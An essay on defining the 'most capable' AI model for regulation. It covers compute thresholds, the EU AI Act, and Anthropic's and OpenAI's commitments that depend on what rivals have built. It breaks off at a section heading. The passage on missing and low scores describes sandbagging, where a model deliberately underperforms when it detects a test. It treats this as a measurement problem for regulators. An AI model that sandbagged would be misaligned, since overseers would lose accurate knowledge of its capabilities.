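# Identifying the most capable AI model when developers and states keep secrets

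## What it means for a rule to depend on the most capable model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They currently include the best of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models, which write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that place extra duties on the companies that build such models, such as reporting incidents and publishing risk assessments. Each law has to distinguish frontier models from the rest, usually with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity.

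Most lawmakers have set the threshold at a fixed number. A frontier-relative rule instead ties it to the most capable model at the time, so the threshold rises as models improve and no legislature has to rewrite it. But to apply the rule, somebody must know which model is the most capable and how capable it is, and that model may be unreleased inside a company or a military programme.

### The trouble with a fixed line

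Most of these laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The choice is reasonable because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, capability tends to rise with compute, and a developer can measure compute and estimate it before training starts, and so learn early whether the law will apply.

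The common American threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. The Biden administration introduced it in an executive order of October 2023, when the most capable models had used about half that amount or less, so it applied only to models whose capabilities were still unknown. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model known to cross it. A few months later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Even its conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, has 61 by 2030. The threshold was meant to cover a handful of systems, and Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls the result of this growth "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk.

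A fixed compute threshold can also miss highly capable models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A law that relied on 10²⁶ FLOP alone could therefore leave out some of the strongest models on sale. Developers can also stay below the threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by pruning a large network. Maldonado notes that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

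McCandlish wants the line lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected that this was too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, and warned of costs for smaller developers. Both could be right. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though the company cannot see their figures. If so, two models of similar ability may differ tenfold or more in training compute, and no single FLOP threshold will separate the leaders from the rest.

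A compute threshold doesn't remove the problem of secrecy either. Developers usually keep their compute totals confidential, so outsiders have to estimate them. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that it believed were above 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that it could not confidently rule out. For several models, it had to estimate compute from test scores, which measure the capability that compute is supposed to stand in for. Those estimates had an average error of a factor of 2.2.

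A regulator could keep the compute threshold and raise it periodically. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the threshold as a number intended to rise so that it affects only a few systems. The United States had trouble with this approach in the 1990s, when its export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the limit, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the unit of measurement itself eventually became obsolete. A deeper problem is that raising the threshold removes surplus models from the category but also exempts more of the efficient ones, while lowering it brings in more of both.

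A rule that measures capability directly can cover models that perform well with little training compute, but only a reference that moves with the technology also keeps more and more models from meeting the standard. An early draft of a California bill, SB 1047, would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained on 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. This included models that reached that performance with less compute, but the standard was fixed at 2024, so more models would have met it each year. Maldonado and Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, argue for a definition that rests on capability and changes with the technology.

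The case for a moving reference also has weak points. Capability is much harder to measure than compute, and a developer can generally measure it only after training, too late for a rule about how to train. More fundamentally, a model does not become safer because somebody has built a better one. Letting models drop out of a category as the frontier passes them makes sense if the worry is abilities that nobody foresaw and that society has had no time to prepare for. But a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, is as dangerous in last year's model as in this year's, so dropping older models makes much less sense if that is the worry. A frontier-relative rule would also miss a model that is dangerous in one field but scores poorly on general tests, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says may result from training on certain kinds of data.

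### Three different frontiers

"The most capable model" can refer to at least three things.

The *actual frontier* is the capability of the best model that exists, even if that model is secret. The *disclosed frontier* is the capability of the best model whose existence and performance are public. The *recorded frontier* is the capability that the body applying the rule has on file and may lawfully use as its reference.

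An episode from December 2026 shows how the first two can differ. Kaplan (2026) published charts of how Anthropic's models had improved since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the last three points were unreleased internal models from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Anyone who had ranked the company by its released models the day before the charts were published would have placed it too low. The charts changed what the public knew about Anthropic's best model without changing the model itself.

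A company can also use a model it has built in its own work, such as research or coding, without releasing it to customers or the public. This is called *internal deployment*. Such a model can have real effects even though it appears in no public ranking.

Disclosure can also be partial. In November OpenAI published measurements of its models going back to GPT-3.5, including one internal model. It reported pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan notes that this number does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Outsiders therefore knew that the internal model existed and what its pretraining loss was, but they could not tell from this what the finished model could do. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting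 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss at OpenAI had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If capability is speeding up in a roughly similar way, a few months' delay in disclosure now hides more progress than it used to.

The recorded frontier can also fall behind the disclosed one simply because an authority works from a list that is some months old, or accepts only the tests it commissioned itself. Sexton's memo of May 2026 illustrates how this could happen. It names one frontier model from each of seven companies, which is not the same as naming the seven most capable models. Anthropic's entry is Claude Opus 4.7, although the memo also says that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organisations because those models were skilled at cyberattack and defence. A regulator that adopted a list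 like this would probably have started with a reference point below the frontier already disclosed.

The record can also include capabilities the public doesn't know about, if developers file confidential results. Or officials may have seen a better model under a confidentiality agreement but have no right to use what they saw. A law's wording matters here. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act refers to capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" models.

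A rule's scope can also create a gap between its reference model and the actual frontier. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed compute threshold, and excludes military uses. That exclusion is reasonable in a study, but in a rule it would put the reference below the actual frontier whenever the most capable model belonged to a military.

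### The reference and the margin

Most of the rules in question share a simple form:

T = F − m

A rule of this kind applies to any model whose capability is at least a threshold T, where T = F − m. F is the reference capability, and the margin m is how far below it a model may fall and still be covered. With a margin of zero, the rule covers only the best model and any that tie with it. A wider margin also covers less capable models. Subtracting m from F requires a common scale. One candidate is a capability index, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests.

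The drafters of a rule may mean the actual frontier when they write F, but whoever applies the rule can only use the recorded one. If the recorded frontier is lower than the actual one by a gap g, the working threshold is the actual frontier minus the margin m minus g. Any error in the recorded frontier shifts the threshold by the same amount, so understating the frontier has the same effect as widening the margin without anyone's approval.

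Some definitions express the margin as time. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. In the formula, T is then last year's value of F, and m is how much the frontier has advanced since. The margin therefore shrinks when progress slows, leaving very few systems in scope, and widens when progress speeds up. The paper acknowledges this problem and recommends that any legal version of the threshold be easy to change.

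The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition, but it compares a model only with others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model is frontier if it outperforms all of them. An internal model can therefore qualify, but it cannot raise the threshold for other models.

### Three families of rule

*Coverage rules* set requirements for models at or near the frontier. For example, a law might require outside safety testing of every model that scores within a set margin of the best one.

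*Availability rules* relax restrictions on a model that is no more capable than what others have already made available. For example, a government might drop the export licence for a model once a foreign company offers an equally capable one to anyone who wants it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, matter a great deal to these rules because their developers cannot take back downloaded copies.

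*Lead-dependent duties* bind a developer only while it is ahead of its rivals. For example, a company might promise to delay a risky model for further safety work, but only as long as no competitor has one as good. Some companies' written commitments include conditions like this.

The reference, F, means something slightly different in each family of rules. For a coverage rule, F is the best model of all. For an availability rule, F is the best model that people can already get, and the margin is usually zero. For a lead-dependent duty, F is the best model among a developer's rivals, because it is compared with the developer's own best model. A secret model may therefore distort one kind of rule but not another. For instance, a model that its maker has never offered to anyone is irrelevant to an availability rule but may be the right reference for a coverage rule.

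### Missing scores and low scores

A model's score depends partly on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The same model may fail a task when it has one attempt and no tools, but succeed when it can run code and try again, so a tester with a small budget can unintentionally record too low a score. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* treats the boundary of the frontier as shifting with tools, permissions and operating environments as well as with the models.

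*Withholding* means keeping a finished model, or its results, from the public or the regulator for any reason, including good ones such as giving software companies time to fix the weaknesses the model can find. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer can cause it, for example by training a model to do badly on certain questions, and a model can also cause it by holding back when it detects a test.

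Withholding leaves the regulator with no score, while sandbagging leaves it with one that is too low, so the remedies differ. A regulator facing withholding needs the power to find out what a company has built, through reporting duties, inspections or whistleblowers. If the problem is sandbagging, it already has the model and needs better elicitation and a way to tell whether the model can't do a task or is deliberately underperforming. A developer could do both at once by hiding a model from the public and giving the regulator a weakened version.

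Anyone who writes or applies a frontier-relative rule therefore has to answer three questions. Who measures capability, and with how much access? Does the reference include only models on sale, or also those used internally, held by militaries or located in other countries? Who can change the result by releasing a model, holding it back or letting it score badly?

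## Laws and company policies that refer to the frontier

Few rules refer to the most capable model. The European Union's AI Act does so in a definition, and a short-lived American export rule compared closed models with the best open-weight one. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made some of their safety measures depend on what their rivals have built. These laws and policies differ in whose models count and who makes the comparison, and they give quite different results when the best model is secret.

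### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model falls into this category mainly by having "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, so on paper the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

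In practice, the AI Act relies mostly on a fixed compute threshold, which applies without anyone having to know which model is best. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The count includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

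The frontier becomes relevant when a provider disputes the presumption. With its notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 explain how it would treat such arguments. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the provider must supply evidence about what the model can do, and good safeguards are not enough. The Commission also keeps wide discretion to decide whether a model matches "the most advanced models", a standard it left broad because it expects the standard to change.

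Suppose a provider has trained a model on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to show that it is well behind the leaders. The stronger the leaders look, the easier this is. If another company is keeping the best model secret, the Commission will compare the provider's model with a weaker one and may wrongly reject the provider's claim. The provider can't correct the mistake because it doesn't know about the secret model, and the company that does know has little reason to help a rival escape regulation. Secrecy about the best models therefore tends to keep more of the other models within the scope of the rules.

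The Commission makes the comparison itself when it designates a model below the compute threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those described in Article 51. This power will matter more as developers learn to build strong models with less compute. If the most capable models are secret, designation is easier in one respect, because the model is compared with weaker ones. But somebody has to notice the model first, and the panel has no basis for an alert if a company keeps a small, very capable model entirely to itself.

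The criteria for designation also include the number of users, the size and quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Some of these, such as the number of users, don't measure capability, so the Commission could probably designate a very widely used model without deciding which model is the most capable. A provider can later ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

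Two words in the definition are ambiguous. The first is "recorded", because Article 3(64) does not specify who must record the capabilities, or where. Public benchmark scores presumably count. Confidential results in the Commission's files might too, although a provider could hardly check a comparison with results it isn't allowed to see. The second is the plural "models". If a model has to match the best one, only a handful will ever have high-impact capabilities, and nearly every provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could rebut the presumption that its model has them. If matching the weakest member of a leading group is enough, rebuttals will rarely succeed. Researchers have proposed a scoring method that would make the comparison more exact. Even so, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping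 before putting them on the market, so a hidden model may not count as one of "the most advanced".

The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and add benchmarks and indicators, so that the test reflects the state of the art. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. If the aim is to cover only a few models, better algorithms would be a reason to lower the threshold and more efficient hardware a reason to raise it. The article's text has not changed since its adoption, according to Holistic AI's *Article 51*, a copy checked against the EU's official version.

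### Thresholds tied to the largest training run

The Commission would not have to revise a threshold that moved automatically. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examine one such threshold, which they call frontier-connected. It covers every model whose training compute is within a set distance of the largest training run so far. They consider distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, so a model is covered if it used at least about a third, a tenth or a thirtieth of the largest run's compute.

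For example, they suggest that a regulator could fix the reference for three months at a time. Developers would have extra reporting or transparency duties for any model trained in those months that came within one order of magnitude of the reference or exceeded it. A developer could then tell before training whether the rule would apply.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They expect the total computing power used for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, which is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assume that 40% of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of it went into models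 within one order of magnitude of the largest. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and got the following medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
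| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude, new that year | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within 1 order of magnitude, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within 1.5 orders of magnitude, new that year | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

The contrast is smaller than it looks in the table, because the counts for fixed thresholds are cumulative while those for frontier-connected thresholds restart each year. Between 2027 and 2028, the median count for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold rises by 48, compared with 15 new models for the middle frontier-connected threshold. That ratio is about three to one, whereas the table seems to show eleven to one.

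The stable counts also follow rather directly from the assumptions. If models within one order of magnitude of the largest take 90% of the year's training compute, their number is roughly

N ≈ 0.9 / (s × a)

where s is the largest run's share of that compute and a is the average size of these models as a fraction of the largest. Total compute has dropped out, so growth in the industry's spending makes no difference. With s at 16%, near the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning use, and a at 40%, N is about 14, close to their forecast. The number stays stable only if training remains about as concentrated as they assume. If twice as many companies could afford the largest runs, s would fall by half and the count would double.

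The 90% intervals from Kumar and Manning's model contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but the data used to fit the model included those years, so this is a fairly weak check. The intervals are also wide, so a regulator that hired enough staff to supervise 15 new models in 2028 might have to supervise 35.

A secret training run would make this threshold too low. Suppose the largest known run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the margin is one order of magnitude, so the rule covers models from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP upwards. If a company has secretly finished a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold should be 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the rule covers models that its drafters meant to leave out. As under the AI Act, the leader's secrecy burdens smaller developers.

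Like any measure based on compute, the threshold would also miss a leading model built with unusually efficient algorithms. One enormous but badly executed training run would raise the threshold and exempt other models from its requirements without advancing the frontier of capability. Kumar and Manning leave open whether a relative threshold is better. They say the answer depends partly on whether a model's risks come from the absolute amount of compute or from the model's position relative to the frontier.

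### The best open-weight model as a reference

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

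The exemption is an availability rule, and it handles secrecy well because its reference point is public by definition. The government can ignore a secret model in a California or Beijing laboratory, since foreign buyers can't get it.

Measurement is harder, because a company seeking this kind of exemption has to show that its closed model is weaker than the open one, which gives it a reason to test its own model badly. A company can also gain the exemption if the best open-weight model improves, which any developer in the world can bring about by publishing the weights of a stronger model. If a Chinese company released a very strong open-weight model, the release would free weaker American models from American controls. That may be the right result, since the capability would already be available, but it means that whoever is most willing to publish sets the reference point.

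### Anthropic's duty to delay when it is ahead

Companies have written duties into their own safety policies that depend on whether they are ahead of competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has an appendix of such commitments. Under the main one, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This applies only if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".

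"Highly capable" here means that a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and development. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

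The baseline for this doubling is both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold in that year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the rate.

This first condition depends only on Anthropic's own work, but the second concerns its rivals and is unusually demanding. It covers what they will "soon" develop as well as what they have now, so even a complete list of existing models would not show whether it is met. It also applies to every competitor at once. For example, Sexton's list of frontier developers included six companies besides Anthropic. If Anthropic were 95% sure that each of the six was not close, and the six cases were independent, it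 would be only 74% sure that none of them was.

So rivals can keep the duty from applying by being secretive, even if they don't have a strong model, because as long as Anthropic can't tell whether they have one, it lacks clear evidence that they don't. The opposite burden of proof would require Anthropic to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close. Both versions lead to the same decision whenever the evidence is good.

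| What Anthropic can establish | Duty as written | Duty with the opposite burden |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly, no rival is close | Delay | Delay |
| The evidence is unclear | No duty to delay | Delay |
| Clearly, a rival is close | No duty to delay | No duty to delay |

The middle row is the usual case because developers keep their best models private. Anthropic warns in its policy that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgment.

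Which burden is better depends on which mistake is worse. Let q be the probability that some rival will soon have a highly capable model. Let B be the benefit of delaying if no rival is close, and C the harm of delaying if one is. Delay is then the better choice when (1 − q)B > qC, that is, when

q < B / (B + C)

If "clear evidence" means being 95% sure, Anthropic has to delay only when q is below 5%. That cutoff makes sense if C is 19 times as large as B, meaning that falling behind a less careful rival is far worse than skipping a delay that would not have put the company behind. The opposite burden of proof, with the same 95% standard, makes sense only if B is 19 times as large as C. Anthropic has not published numbers like these. Someone who thought the two mistakes were about equally bad would choose neither burden and ask which situation is more likely.

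The burden of proof also affects what a company wants to find out. Under the existing wording, Anthropic has no commercial reason to investigate how far behind its rivals are, because proof of a large lead would oblige it to slow down. If the burden were reversed, Anthropic would have a strong reason to look for evidence that a rival was close, but a rival could then hide its progress and wait for Anthropic to stop.

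The duty begins only with clear evidence of a lead, but it lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Rumours about a rival's unreleased model could change that belief and so end the duty, even if they fell well short of proof.

Anthropic separately commits to match or exceed its competitors' level of protection, and to delay if necessary, if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Secrecy also keeps this commitment from taking effect, because Anthropic cannot reach that conclusion about all competitors if even one reveals nothing about its safeguards. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any markedly better safety measure that a competitor has introduced, if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it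 does not promise to delay for this.

### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic first disclosed in the paperwork for its stock market listing that it had met its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

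The day before, the company had concluded with some uncertainty that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

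It is less clear whether the determination satisfies even the first condition for a delay. Appendix A applies to a highly capable *model* that Anthropic has built or is about to build, but the determination is based on a pace of progress and on future models. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The condition is probably met if those models are a few weeks away, but not if they are a year away.

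The second condition requires a separate finding about rivals. The best public clue to Anthropic's view is an essay from the end of November by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". That is hard to reconcile with clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, unless "soon" means weeks. A critic writing as CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the company's lead to be less than a month when it matters.

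Neither the determination nor Amodei's remark is a ruling under Appendix A. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. Its policy page, updated on December 2, still lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026), so the commitments about competitors still apply as written.

The company has also slowed down in ways that don't depend on Appendix A. Amodei disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using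 that model for research on making future models more capable.

This last promise is another frontier-relative rule, and its effect depends on whose frontier Amodei means. If he means Anthropic's own best model, the company can apply the rule without knowing anything about its rivals. If he means the best model anywhere, Anthropic would have to wait only when it took the lead, and a rival could cancel the wait by announcing a better model.

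The effect may be small in either case. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which Anthropic keeps to the waiting period while AI takes over more and more of its research. The median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14 days as plainly inadequate. Amodei presents them as a small first step and wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days of every frontier developer.

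### Should a company slow down alone?

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, of February 2026, abandoned this approach. The company says it was responding to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it won't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

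This is a reasonable argument for the burden of proof in Appendix A. A company that delayed whenever it was unsure about its rivals would often stop while others continued. But the argument assumes that falling behind does great harm to safety, and critics could cite Amodei's own account against that assumption. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers and so push other companies to adopt them. Amodei thinks this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but he concedes that it still works to some extent when Anthropic is behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

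Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses both concessions to argue that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to the front to raise standards, and that it could have raised standards from second place. If he is right, C in the formula above is smaller than Anthropic supposes, and the company should be willing to delay on weaker evidence. It is hard to judge how much smaller, because nobody has measured how Anthropic's influence on its competitors' safety practices varies with its distance from the front, and most of the anecdotes come from Anthropic itself.

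Other critics worry less about the reasoning than about its effect on other developers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But GovAI's researchers also fear that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If several companies adopt duties that apply only to a clear leader, and all of them keep their best models secret, each can truthfully report that it has no clear evidence of a lead, so none has to delay even though one of them is ahead.

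Defenders of the new policy can reply that the old commitments were never as firm as they looked. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives its author's personal views rather than Anthropic's, points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. On this view, the new version mostly states openly what the old one already allowed.

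After the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) gave one of the harsher readings in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluding that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access but would otherwise slow down only together with the rest of the industry. That reading is now partly out of date, because a month later Anthropic unilaterally announced its training delay and its waiting period. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to pause even in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. Both measures are voluntary, however, and Anthropic can reverse them without finding that anything about its rivals has changed.

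The policy places one internal check on arguments about rivals. Anthropic may judge that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but justify going ahead partly because competitors' models create much of that risk anyway. It must then set out in its regular risk reports what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report. Directors would then see the evidence about rivals, but in a comparison that the company's own staff had prepared, with the same gaps where competitors had disclosed nothing.

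### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to lower its safeguards in a particular area, such as biological weapons, if another developer produces or releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same help from another.

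Before making the change, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the rival's model has created this situation. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's normal requirements therefore stay in place while the facts about the rival are uncertain, whereas a rumour about a competitor's secret model might be enough to end Anthropic's duty to delay.

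The two clauses differ partly in subject. Anthropic's is about who is ahead, while OpenAI's is about whether a dangerous capability has already been released, which makes it closer to an availability rule. A release is also much easier to confirm than the absence of a secret model. OpenAI can test a rival's product, whereas Anthropic would have to establish that several companies have nothing comparable in development. OpenAI's clause is weakest in its comparison of safeguards, because a rival may have protections that outsiders can't see, such as user monitoring, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in concluding that the rival's protections are poor.

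## Measuring which model is the most capable

All of these rules require comparing models, and most comparisons start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, marked to give each model a percentage score. No single benchmark can settle which model is best, because each covers a narrow range of skills and reveals little about which of two models is more capable when both score near 0% or near 100%. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that scores approach 100%, within one to three years. Producing one ranking therefore requires combining many results into one number.

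### A scoring method for the AI Act

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a way to compare models' capabilities, developed for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The method would help officials decide, as the AI Act requires, whether a model matches "the most advanced" ones. The paper demonstrates it on 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 has hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming exercises.

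The method begins by standardising the scores. For each benchmark, it subtracts the average score and divides by the spread, so that a test with widely scattered results doesn't dominate. It then uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores along which the models differ most. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so this sum, the first principal component, serves as a measure of general capability. Finally, the regulator picks a reference model and compares the others with it. In the example, the reference is OpenAI's GPT-4o. If M, G, L and H are a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the equation is

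Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

GPT-4o scores 0.99, which becomes the threshold. Now take an invented model that gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 85% on HumanEval. Its score is

1.82 + 1.635 + 1.15 + 1.683 − 5.25 ≈ 1.04

The model therefore narrowly qualifies as having high-impact capabilities. If it got about four more of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions wrong (two percentage points), it would score 0.97 and no longer qualify.

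To save the expense of running every test on weaker models, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest screening models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is excluded. The next stage requires at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models take the other tests, which in the full proposal include two more expensive ones for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. The percentages are only illustrative, but any such screen can exclude a capable model because of its score on the first test alone. A model that scored 64% on MMLU-Pro and equalled OpenAI's o3-mini on the other three tests would be excluded before anyone calculated its overall score, which would be 2.69, far above the threshold.

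The proposal calls for new benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months. It would drop a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of its ceiling. Frequent revision is essential because the four tests in the example are now out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that HumanEval had saturated by May 2025. A model with full marks on every test would score 4.90, and o3-mini had reached 3.11 by February 2025, so the equation has little room to separate the leading models of late 2026.

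The method also relies on the regulator to decide which models are the "most advanced", a question that the AI Act leaves open. The regulator must decide this first, because at each update the threshold is meant to fall between the weakest model in that group and the strongest model outside it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking's stability by removing one benchmark at a time and comparing the new order with the old using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. This suggests that the ranking is stable overall, but most pairs are easy to put in order because the 33 models range from very weak to very strong. The top of the list is less stable. OpenAI's o1-preview, in second place, beat the leader, o3-mini, on two of the four tests, and o3-mini's lead of 0.3 came entirely from mathematics. Without the mathematics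 term, and with the other coefficients unchanged, o1-preview would be ahead by 0.2. Such a change in order would hardly matter to a coverage rule with a wide margin, but it could decide who has a duty that depends on being in the lead.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

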